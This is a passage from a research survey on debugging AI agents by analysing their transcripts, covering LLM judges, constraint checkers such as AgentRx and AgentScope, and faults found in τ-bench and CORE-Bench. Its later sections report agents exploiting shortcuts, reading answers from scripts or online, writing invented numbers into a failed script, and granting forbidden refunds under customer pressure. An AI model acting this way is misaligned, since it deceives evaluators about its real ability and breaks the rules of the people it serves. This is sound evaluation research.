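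FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes how the company, which builds AI research and forecasting agents, changed its debugging method as models improved. It first used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find problems in whole transcripts, but Sonnet often accepted an agent's claim to have found the right answer. The company then wrote dozens of narrow prompts, each for one kind of error, such as invented facts or misused tools, and still missed many errors. Applying every prompt to every step improved accuracy significantly but cost too much to use at scale. The prompts also caught only the kinds of failure someone had anticipated, and they needed updating when the agents changed.

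FutureSearch now has Claude Opus 4.6 read the whole transcript in one session, with examples of common failures and instructions for forming and testing hypotheses. FutureSearch reports that this catches problems people overlook when they skim. It supports this with a few example reviews but doesn't count the problems Opus missed. The new set-up also gives Opus access to the agent's code and lets it run experiments, so the better model may not explain all of the improvement.

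Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) supports combining a whole-run reading with critiques of individual steps. Atla, a company that sells automated error detection, had a judge predict which τ-bench runs had failed. The judge caught 55% of the failures when it read the whole transcript at once, and 72% when critiques of the individual steps were added to the transcript. Atla doesn't report how many successful runs the judge wrongly called failures, and a judge given more criticism may simply predict failure more often. The result is still compatible with that of Yehudai and colleagues, who found that whole-run scores did best, because their whole-run judge also considered the quality of the steps.

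### With or without later steps

The designer must also decide whether a judge assessing one step can see later steps. Pisupati and colleagues hid later steps from their judges, and Agentic CLEAR's step judge sees only the input and output of the call it assesses. Hiding later steps prevents the judge from using a bad ending to find fault with a step that was reasonable at the time. It also lets the judge work while the agent is still running.

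The drawback is that the judge can't identify which errors mattered. In the refund run, it wouldn't detect that the agent recovered from the error at step 3 but not from the one at step 5.

Docent lets users choose how much of the transcript the judge sees, for example only the three messages on either side of an error. The comparisons by Atla and by Yehudai and colleagues don't show how much hindsight helps or harms, because their step judges and whole-run judges differed both in how much they assessed at once and in whether they saw later steps.

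### Open descriptions or fixed categories

Atla had expert annotators review about 50 failed τ-bench runs, roughly 700 steps in all. The annotators agreed closely on which steps contained errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.865. When they had to choose an error type from a fixed list, alpha fell to 0.094, little better than chance. Their written critiques were still similar, with an alpha of 0.759 after Atla grouped them by meaning.

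At step 5 of the refund run, for example, one annotator might choose "misread tool output", another "wrong action" and another "failed to verify", even though all three could write that the agent picked the steel bottle instead of the glass one. People can agree on categories after working on the definitions together, as they did for MAST (kappa of 0.88), but agreement isn't automatic (Atla's alpha was 0.094).

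Open critiques still need grouping before anyone can count them, and the grouping method affects how useful the groups are. Atla first put many critiques into one prompt and asked a model for patterns. The results were often vague, such as "inappropriate handoffs". Atla then converted each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped critiques whose embeddings were close together. A model described each group separately. This split the handoff problem into agents handing over to an agent that didn't exist and agents failing to hand over to support.

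An LLM judge rated 87.5% of the embedding-based patterns as specific, and 54.7% of the others. Atla had aligned this judge with three people's criteria, but its recall was only 0.714 on a small dataset, so the exact percentages are weaker evidence than the examples.

The choice of judge also affects how specific the critiques are. In Agentic CLEAR, issue descriptions averaged 67 characters with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 130 with GPT-5. For the same coding benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B wrote "Misused tool arguments or invoked the wrong tool", while GPT-5 identified a database query that broke because the agent hadn't updated the aliases. A developer could start fixing the second problem straight away.

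### Should people read first?

Many practitioners object to starting with an LLM judge. They think someone who knows the product must first read a sample of runs, because a model that isn't given categories produces vague ones and doesn't separate out the failures that matter. Atla credits Shreya Shankar and Hamel Husain, who teach evaluation methods, with popularising this kind of error analysis, which starts with free-form notes on individual runs and then groups them into categories. Dubois and colleagues also put manual reading before any scanner, and warn that this step is tempting to rush or skip.

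FutureSearch's experience supports the objection. One of its agents had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November. It found data only for October, stopped looking, and reported the wrong answer. When FutureSearch simply asked Claude Code to review the transcript, Claude Code missed the problem and didn't check what the right answer was. It found the problem when given the company's examples and instructions. FutureSearch had those examples because its staff had spent a lot of time reading transcripts.

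GPT-5 had no list of failure types in Agentic CLEAR, yet it identified issues as specific as agents buying items left in a shopping cart from earlier and dropping attachments from emails. This weakens the claim that categories will be vague. But a specific category can still be wrong or unimportant, and someone who hasn't read any runs will struggle to notice. On the airline tasks, a developer who knew the policy would see at once that the rubrics rewarded agents for granting forbidden requests.

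Supporters of automated reading reply that people and models can divide the work. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing the sample for human reading deliberately:

- passes and failures, across a range of transcript lengths
- tasks on which repeated runs gave different results
- runs that hit a limit or a tool error
- successes that took suspiciously few steps
- failures on easy tasks by models that solved harder ones

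The reader turns their notes into definitions, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a judge applies these to every run. Dubois and colleagues advise including an "other" category that requires an explanation, so that the judge can report problems that weren't in the sample. People then read those cases, and any that several judges disagree on, and revise the definitions. The refusal scanner and MAST both began this way.

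This reply answers most of the objection, because people decide what counts as a failure and the judge does most of the reading. It works less well for failures that are absent from the sample and that the judge misses, such as requests the agent forgot, so someone also has to read runs the judge passed.

The reading has to continue after the definitions are written. A new judge may interpret the same definitions differently, so Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole scanner again whenever the model changes. The agent's failures also change as developers fix old problems and introduce new ones. Atla spent several weeks revising its fixed categories as it moved between three benchmarks. When it instead grouped the critiques from scratch, it could no longer trace earlier failure modes. Its solution is to regroup regularly and match each new group to the old group that shares the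 most members with it. A developer who has fixed the confusion between bottles can then check whether that group is shrinking and read the runs in any group that has no earlier match.

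## The case for diagnoses built on explicit checks

A critique that wrongly blames the refund agent for not using a gift card can sound as convincing as one that correctly blames the mix-up between the bottles. To tell which is right, a developer has to read the run and the shop's policy and redo the diagnosis. *SymDiag* (2026), which deals with errors in models' reasoning rather than in agent runs, likewise argues that judges' critiques are difficult to audit and that judges may prefer reasoning that is fluent but logically flawed. *DCFA* (2026) adds that models reading an unstructured transcript often overemphasise whatever stands out. In the refund run, that is the harmless error message at step 3.

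The alternative is to split the diagnosis into small questions with definite answers, such as whether the agent quoted the right price, and to record the answers so that a reader can check them in seconds. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues published in February 2026, as a replacement for having a single model "guess" the error.

### How AgentRx works

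AgentRx takes as input a failed run, the descriptions of the agent's tools and any policy the agent had to follow. Agent frameworks log runs in different ways, so AgentRx first converts the log into a common format, a numbered list of steps, each with its messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions the run should satisfy. It derives global constraints from the tool descriptions and the policy alone, so they apply to every run of that agent. It derives dynamic constraints from the run itself, so AgentRx can compare later steps with what earlier ones established. The model can write dynamic constraints one step at a time, using only the run so far, or all at once from the whole transcript, which is cheaper.

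Each constraint has a guard, which determines when the constraint applies (for example, "this step calls the return tool"), and an assertion that must then hold. Some assertions are short Python programs. In one τ-bench run, the agent told a customer the wrong number of available T-shirt options. The generated program found the latest product data, counted the variants marked as available, and compared the total with the agent's figure. Other assertions are plain-English questions that a language model answers. The model marks each criterion as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear, and only a clear fail counts as a violation.

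AgentRx tests every applicable constraint at every step and collects the failures in a violation log:

V = {(k, C, e) : constraint C applies at step k and fails there, with evidence e}

Finally, a judge reads the task, the transcript and the log, usually with a checklist of yes/no questions for each category of failure. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain why the run failed. It is told that some violations may be false alarms or irrelevant, and it can override them.

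### The refund run under AgentRx

For the refund run, the constraints might include these:

| Step | Constraint | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The order number starts with "#" | Tool description | Violated |
| 5 | The refund goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Policy | Satisfied |
| 5 | The amount offered equals the price of the item the customer asked to return | Customer's request and step 4 | Violated: 54 dollars instead of 48 |
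| 6 | The customer has already said yes to this action | Policy | Satisfied |
| 6 | The item number belongs to the glass bottle | Customer's request and step 4 | Violated |

The log would have three entries, for steps 3, 5 and 6. The judge should dismiss the error at step 3, which the agent corrected, and choose step 5 over step 6 because the error at step 5 came first and led to the one at step 6. A suitable category would be "misinterpretation of tool output".

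The log supports the claims that an error occurred, that it was at step 5, and that the price was wrong. But the judge still has to decide whether step 3 was harmless and step 5 was fatal, and no constraint checks that decision.

The diagnosis also depends on whether the model generates the right constraint. Barke and colleagues show one that AgentRx generated for τ-bench. This constraint requires the agent to describe an action and get an explicit yes before carrying it out. It checks that the description matches the tool call by comparing order numbers or user IDs, but not item numbers, so the refund run would pass this check if the agent named the order at step 5.

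### The AgentRx benchmark

To test the system, Barke and colleagues labelled the critical step and the type of failure in 115 failed runs: 29 from the τ-bench shop, 44 from Magentic-One, and 42 from Flash, a team of agents that follows troubleshooting guides for incidents in cloud services. The collection has since grown to 170 runs, but the results below are for the original 115. The annotators started without categories and revised their list until new runs produced no new kinds of failure, ending with nine categories. The table gives each category's share of the critical failures, in per cent.

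| Category | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence failure | Skipped required steps or added unplanned ones | 10 | 24 | 18 |
| Invention of new information | Used facts found nowhere in the run | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Invalid invocation | Made a malformed tool call | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Misread a result | 24 | 33 | 34 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstood the user's goal | 24 | 0 | 9 |
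| Under-specified user intent | Lacked information needed for the task | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | Had no tool for the request | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Guardrails triggered | Met a safety or access block | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| System failure | Lost connection to a tool | 3 | 14 | 2 |

Barke and colleagues then gave the judge, GPT-5, different combinations of evidence. The next table shows how often, in per cent, it named the exact step that was labelled. The model wrote the constraints all at once, except in the last row, where it wrote them step by step.

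| Runs | Transcript only | With checklist | With violation log | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (29) | 32.2 | 32.2 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Flash (42) | 80.9 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Magentic-One, up to 50 steps (27) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 46.9 |

In the shop, the violation log accounts for nearly all of the gain. The best result was 54.0%, up from 32.2%, when the judge used the log to choose the step and then chose the category in a second call. In that setting, the judge's step was on average 2.4 steps from the labelled one, down from 5.7. But with only 29 runs, the improvement amounts to about six more correct diagnoses, and it comes from the best of several settings.

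The log made almost no difference on Flash, where runs have a median of three steps and the judge was already right four times out of five. On Magentic-One it made the judge worse. Barke and colleagues report step accuracies for AgentRx of 83.3% on Flash and 31.8% on Magentic-One, but both figures come from the checklist alone, so they are not evidence for constraints. Neither domain has a written policy to derive rules from. Magentic-One runs are also more than three times as long as the shop's, and Barke and colleagues suspect that writing all the constraints at once is unreliable for runs of that length. Writing them step by step helped slightly for the shorter runs, but in the shop it lowered the best result to 41.4%.

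Microsoft advertises gains of 23.6 percentage points in locating failures and 22.9 in naming their causes. In the published results, the largest gains over the plain judge are 21.8 and 20.7 points, both on the shop tasks. A developer whose agent browses the web without a rulebook can expect much smaller gains.

On the shop tasks, Barke and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The judge found 41.4% of the critical steps with only global constraints, 43.7% with only dynamic constraints, and 48.3% with both. In the step-by-step setting, removing the plain-English checks, which a language model carried out, cut accuracy from 41.4% to 36.8%, losing half of the gain over the plain judge. Those checks are harder for a reader to verify than a comparison of two prices.

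The plain judge was already fairly strong, because its prompt included the nine categories and the annotators' procedure for finding the critical step. A judge using a lightly modified prompt from Who&When, an earlier collection of failed multi-agent runs, found only 17.2% of the critical steps in the shop runs. Better instructions therefore added 15 points without any of AgentRx's checks.

### AgentScope

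AgentRx writes new constraints for each agent and run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which checks every run against the same ten properties after turning the transcript into a graph.

Each step becomes a node that contains the step's content, the role of the agent that took it, and a summary in fixed fields. The fields cover the step's purpose, the agent's reasoning and actions, and signals such as missing information or an intention to stop. Links between nodes show where one step controls another or supplies it with data. A model that checks step 40 can look up the purpose of step 39 instead of inferring it from a long log.

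Bi and colleagues call the ten properties "neural invariants". An invariant is a condition that should hold throughout a run, and these are neural because a language model evaluates part of each condition. Each one rules out a failure mode:

- Reasoning: using wrong or invented context, ignoring instructions, lacking necessary information, or overlooking information that is present.
- Control flow: continuing after the task is finished, stopping too early, or looping.
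- Action: acting against the preceding reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, or getting an error from a tool.

The invariant against acting contrary to the reasoning, for example, fails under this condition:

violation = there is an action step t for which aligned(purpose of step t − 1, action at step t) is false

Here "aligned" calls a language model, which receives the stated purpose, the tool and the tool's arguments, and returns true or false with a reason. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate until all checks finish. A final judge then picks the violation whose later effects best explain the outcome.

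Fixed properties need no policy document, but they can fit a particular error badly. In the refund run, the agent meant to return "the water bottle" and did return a water bottle, so its action might count as aligned. Step 5 looks like a case of overlooked information, but the check for that starts with steps where the agent says something is missing, and the refund agent never said so. The check on instructions might catch the mistake, but it examines final outputs and would probably point to a later step.

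Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on their own benchmark, AgentErrata. They collected successful runs from three agent frameworks on web and coding tasks, then injected failures that would make each run fail. For some failures they replayed the run with a fault at a chosen step, and for others they edited the transcript afterwards. They checked the results by hand and kept 303 runs. AgentScope named the exact step in 30.0% of them with GPT-4o as the underlying model, 31.4% with GPT-5.1 and 35.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The better of two plain prompts from Who&When managed 8.9%, 3.3% and 17.8%. (The judges did not have the task's correct solution, though supplying it made little difference to AgentScope.)

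These gains are large, but Bi and colleagues used the same ten failure modes to design the checks and to choose which failures to inject. AgentErrata therefore can't show how well AgentScope diagnoses failures outside that list. Access to the list doesn't explain the whole gap, since a plain judge with the ten categories in its prompt still located under 4% of the failures. That judge named the right category in about 20% of runs, compared with about 45% for AgentScope, when a match with any category a system predicted counted as correct.

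Bi and colleagues don't report results for AgentScope without the graph or without the invariants, so the contribution of each is unknown. Other work supports using a graph. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a graph of a failed run and navigate it to find the critical error. Richer representations of the run consistently improved accuracy across several models. *DeFA* (2026) also links steps before looking for the error, connecting tool requests to their results and delegated tasks to the steps that carry them out. Organising a run in these ways doesn't require a list of rules, so some of the benefit of explicit checks may come from better organised transcripts.

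AgentScope is slow and makes many model calls because it is thorough. It took about 25 seconds and 7 calls to diagnose a 4-step run, and about 750 seconds and 242 calls to diagnose a 120-step run. Looking for loops took longest, because AgentScope compares many pairs of segments.

### How checks go wrong

A language model writes AgentRx's constraints, and it can write bad ones. For instance, the T-shirt program takes the agent's figure to be the number directly before the word "available" or, if there isn't one, the first number in the message. If an agent correctly said, "We have 12 options, and 10 of them are available," the program would take 12 as the figure, compare it with the 10 available variants, and log a false violation that looks as well supported as a real one.

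A check can also find a real violation that didn't cause the failure. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the τ-bench shop. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of a pending order. The agent said this was possible, although the shop can only cancel whole orders, and at step 33 it cancelled everything. AgentRx picked step 11, where the agent had replied to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it had nothing to do with the cancelled order. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a real violation can also come after the critical failure and result from it.

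Other failures break no stated rule. Under-specified requests were the most common category in the shop, with 8 of the 29 runs. In one, the task didn't say which of the shop's several black lamps the customer wanted, and the annotators attributed the failure to the simulated user. An agent could follow the whole policy and still fail that task, in which case a constraint checker would have nothing relevant to report.

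Phan and colleagues' own system, LiteTrajEval, provides a rough measure of how much simple rules miss. It marks tool outputs as warnings or errors using text patterns that a model writes in advance, then shortens the transcript and sends it to a judge in a single call. Without the judge, the patterns flagged something in only 31% of the failed shop runs and 57% of the failed Magentic-One runs. Adding GPT-5-mini as the judge raised these figures to 90% and 98%. AgentRx's constraints are much richer than these patterns, so they should miss fewer failures, but many agents fail without producing any error message.

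Supporters of explicit checks can fairly answer that these mistakes are visible. Anyone who opens the T-shirt program can see why it would misread the message, and anyone who reads AgentRx's explanation for step 11 can see that it doesn't mention the garden hose. A developer can also correct a faulty global constraint once and reuse it on every later run. That is an advantage over a free-form critique, though neither Barke and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues tested whether people with a violation log catch more of the wrong diagnoses.

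### How much survives a change of judge

When Barke and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with OpenAI's older o3 model on the shop runs, the log and checklist raised accuracy by 9 points, from 32.2% to 41.4%. The log alone added 6 points. With the same evidence, GPT-5 gained 6 points when the constraints were written step by step and 16 when they were written all at once. The benefit therefore isn't limited to GPT-5, but its size is uncertain, especially because each run accounts for more than 3 points of accuracy.

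AgentScope had an advantage on AgentErrata with all three models. Who&When is a more independent test because other researchers labelled its runs. The runs come from both automatically generated and hand-built agent teams. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method identified the exact step, with the better of the two plain prompts for comparison.

| Judge model | Generated teams (126 runs), plain prompt | Generated teams, AgentScope | Hand-built teams (58 runs), plain prompt | Hand-built teams, AgentScope |
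|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 28.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 |

AgentScope's gain over plain prompts on Who&When ranges from 12 points to slightly below zero. With GPT-5.1 the gain disappears, and the plain prompts lead if answers within three steps of the label also count, by 79% to 66% on generated teams and 45% to 29% on hand-built ones. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one, and many of its answers with GPT-5.1 fell later in the same chain of errors. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that results on Who&When can't confirm the large gains on AgentErrata.

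The judges in both sets of experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether newer models need this kind of help. Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that a cheaper method, LiteTrajEval, can compete with AgentRx. They ran LiteTrajEval and a low-cost version of AgentRx on the same 73 runs from AgentRx's benchmark, both with GPT-5-mini, and counted how many annotator-marked failures each method located to within three steps. On the shop runs, AgentRx matched 16 of 27 and LiteTrajEval 23 of 28. The totals differ because Phan and colleagues left out runs in which a method reported no failure. On Magentic-One, AgentRx matched 35 of 77 and LiteTrajEval 64 of 77. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total, and AgentRx cost $2.46.

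The comparison gives LiteTrajEval an advantage because it can flag several steps in a run, as it did for the garden hose, while AgentRx flags only one. The 77 Magentic-One failures came from 43 runs, so a method with one answer per run could rarely match more than 43 of them. The shop, with 27 failures in 25 runs, is a fairer test, although LiteTrajEval still had more guesses there.

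## What critiques have revealed that scores did not

The three views differ first on whether to trust an outcome score without reading the transcripts behind it. People use benchmark scores to decide whether to release or deploy an agent. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this requires three inferences, each of which can fail.

| Inference | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to what the agent can do | The agent passes by a shortcut, or fails because the test is faulty | Cybersecurity agents found the answers to puzzles in online write-ups |
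| From success in the test to usefulness in practice | The test leaves out things that matter to users | Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench |
| From ability to safe use | A correct result hides a harmful action | In nearly 40% of their successful runs, web agents broke a written policy |

Kirgis and colleagues gathered such examples by reading hundreds of transcripts and other evaluators' reports. The examples show that transcripts hold information that scores lack, but in many cases a person found the problem, so they don't show that a language model can extract that information correctly.

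### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds under a written policy. They started with the scores of 13 models on its 50 tasks and picked out tasks that looked suspicious, either because agents succeeded less than 5% of the time or because the more capable models failed relatively more often. They used these tasks to write a rubric.

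The researchers then used Docent to give two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transcript of a failed run together with the policy and the answer key. Under the rubric, a judge should blame the task only if the agent had followed the policy, done what the customer reasonably wanted, and failed because of a fault in the answer key, the database or the instructions. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

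They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark raised average pass^5 (the chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure is 48% below the corrected one, which is the basis for the claim that the benchmark understated the agents' performance by nearly half. The averages are equivalent to passing 10.4 of 50 tasks and 10 of 25, so the faulty tasks contributed only 0.4 of a task, which means agents almost never passed one five times in a row.

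The doubling of the average is easy to overinterpret because the search began with tasks that agents nearly always fail, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The new average describes performance on the 25 sound tasks. It would also describe performance on a repaired benchmark only if the other 25 tasks, once repaired, were about as hard as these.

After finishing their work, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon had already found many of the same faults by hand. The table compares the results from that team and the two judges with the researchers' own manual check. The kappas are calculated from the published counts of agreement.

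| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team, by hand | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 missed two of the 25 faulty tasks and Sonnet missed one, but GPT-5 also wrongly flagged 12 sound tasks and Sonnet 9. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 70% of the benchmark. These figures may overstate the judges' recall, because the researchers did their own check after collecting the judges' flags. Still, Sonnet agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of the 50 tasks, as many as the researchers did. People noticed the odd scores, the models did well at listing suspect tasks, and people then removed the false alarms.

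### Agents that give in to customers

Real customers will press an agent to bend the rules, and in 13 of the 25 sound tasks the simulated customer is told to do so. Kirgis and colleagues had a judge look for runs in which the agent granted a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbids after facing this pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

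An agent that gives in will usually fail the task anyway, because an improper refund leaves the wrong entry in the database. The score therefore shows that the agent failed but not how, and an airline would care a great deal whether its agent refuses valid requests or gives money away. A model made this discovery using a rubric written by people. Kirgis and colleagues publish the rubric but don't report its precision or recall, so the factor of four is less certain than the list of faulty tasks.

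### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues looked for a wider range of behaviour. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to examine 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming), CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers) and the τ-bench airline tasks.

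Each benchmark had six rubrics. Three covered failures: breaking an explicit instruction, failing to use a tool properly, and meeting an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser. Two covered good habits, namely checking results and recovering from mistakes. The sixth covered cheating and shortcuts. The table shows how often, in per cent, the judge flagged each kind of failure in failed runs and in passed runs. (A SciCode run counts as passed here if it solved any part of its task.)

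| Benchmark | Broke an instruction (failed / passed) | Tool failure (failed / passed) | Obstacle (failed / passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 67 / 45 | 32 / 25 | 56 / 2 |
| SciCode | 11 / 0 | 98 / 100 | 44 / 28 |
| CORE-Bench | 63 / 28 | 90 / 84 | 40 / 11 |

Tool failures were nearly universal on SciCode and CORE-Bench, so they explain little about why a run failed. Obstacles look decisive on AssistantBench because that rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly pass. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fixing a flagged failure would have rescued the run or exposed the next failure, because they couldn't afford to rerun the agents from corrected steps.

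Individual cases were more informative than these rates. On the airline tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed only $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, though the customer's budget was $1,000. τ-bench gives both runs a 0, the same score as any other failure.

Shortcuts distort scores in the other direction. Some CORE-Bench agents answered questions about a paper's results without running its code, either by reading the answer in a script or by guessing from prior knowledge. After a script failed to run, DeepSeek V3 wrote invented numbers into it. As *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out, a run that makes up a plausible value can score the same as one that computed it. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. This didn't always inflate the score, because in two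 of the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent didn't use the answer.

The most consequential discovery was a leak in an agent scaffold from the official τ-bench repository. The scaffold gives the agent a file of worked examples before it starts a task. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running it on several models when their Docent analysis showed that the file contained tasks from the test. They discarded all the accuracy results from that scaffold. The wrong refund and the wrong charge came from the same scaffold, so those agents made their mistakes despite the leaked examples. The model-based analysis caught a problem that people had missed, though a simple program that compared the file with the test tasks would also have caught it if someone had written one.

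To check the judge, people reviewed 116 flagged runs. They upheld 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 flags for wrong arguments in the final tool call on τ-bench, and all 31 flags for checking results on CORE-Bench. Precision was high, although 31 out of 31 is still compatible with a true precision of about 89%. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, which would have taken far more work. They also report no human review for the rubrics on shortcuts and obstacles, so the published cases of cheating are better supported than any estimate of how common cheating is.

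### CORE-Bench and the strict grader

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, which requires the agent to install the software and run a paper's code itself. Within days, its score was 95%. The leaderboard team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, credits Nicholas Carlini with the discovery behind the change, and Anthropic also credits one of its researchers. The leaderboard team then spent three days confirming Carlini's results by hand. Neither account mentions a model-written critique.

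Two changes produced the increase. One was Carlini's switch from the team's standard scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which constrains the model less. This raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, about two-thirds of the total gain. The team doesn't know why it helped so much. The older Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with the standard scaffold (51%), according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Only an experiment could have shown whether switching scaffolds would help, because a transcript from one scaffold doesn't show what the model would do in another.

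The remaining 17 points came from correcting faults in the benchmark. Its builders had run every paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around their results. When the code gave the same number each time, the interval had zero width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent lost credit for answering 96.12 where the key had 96.124991. Other questions allowed several valid readings. The team regraded eight tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

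Kapoor and colleagues had used GPT-5 to read transcripts from the same benchmark two months earlier, but they reported none of these grading faults. None of the six rubrics covered whether the grader had rejected a right answer. The agents were also weaker then, so they gave fewer right answers for the grader to reject. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark came out, and the team says many of the faults surfaced only once agents could solve most of the tasks.

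### Asking models to find the faults

More recently, researchers have asked models directly whether tests are faulty. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compares flags from four scanners built in Inspect Scout with human labels on benchmarks including CORE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench. The precision figures below are approximate because they are derived from the published recall and F1 scores.

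| Flaw | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Answer easy to guess | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Broken tools | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

About five out of six of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools were false. Commands routinely fail in agent runs, and the scanner had no information that CORE-Bench leaves software uninstalled on purpose. The human labels aren't fully independent, since the graders could see the scanners' output.

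The scanners nevertheless found real faults in widely used benchmarks, and Mohl and colleagues think their reviewers would have struggled to find some of them unaided. One CORE-Bench task requires the agent to give the labels on two lines of a plot. The agent read them from the plotting script without training the model that the plot describes. The scanners also found unclear answer formats on CORE-Bench, such as a question whose answer key accepts "blue" but not "light blue". Carlini had found similar faults, so a model can detect them when told to look for them.

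*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both models and people to check 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read every run and said whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault. They disagreed about that, or about the type of agent error, in 74 runs, so neither could have done the audit alone. Two groups of people, who hadn't seen the models' answers, reviewed those 74 runs and another 30 on which the models agreed. Of the 150 failure scores, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. The grader had rejected a correct result in 16 cases, and the task was broken in 7, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

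A judge's flag can sometimes be checked without a second reader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses a judge to read 3,810 passing runs and flag passes the agent may not have earned. When the judge suspects that an agent copied a fix from the project's version history, the researchers compare the output of the agent's command with the agent's submission.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

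A supporter of outcome scores can accept all these findings and conclude that with better tasks and graders, nobody would have to read transcripts. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Before looking at any transcripts, Cao went through the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause, with AI tools suggesting candidates, and found 17 places where the text allows more than one reasonable action. One clause allows agents to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents refused to compensate customers who had changed nothing, but the answer key required compensation. No agent passed one of these tasks in 12 attempts.

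In transcripts of failed runs, Cao could then confirm only 5 of the 17 loopholes. These five affected seven airline tasks. The effect lowered GPT-5's overall score by 4.5 points but two other models' scores by less than a point each, so it also distorted the comparison between models. The loopholes affected no retail tasks, because the shop's tools block the disputed actions.

Repairing a benchmark can also be difficult. The next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of Cao's, but did not change the ambiguous policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite correct answers.

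Kirgis and colleagues reply that good design would be enough in theory, but evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially as tasks get longer. CORE-Bench supports this, since its builders validated every paper by hand and still didn't anticipate the ways capable agents would answer. The reply is weaker for contradictions in a policy or an answer key, which a careful author can find before any agent runs.

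### Do only outcomes matter?

A benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold or the environment. On another view, a success achieved through an unexpected shortcut should still count, because finding the shortcut shows ability and separate tests can cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this view confuses a test with real use.

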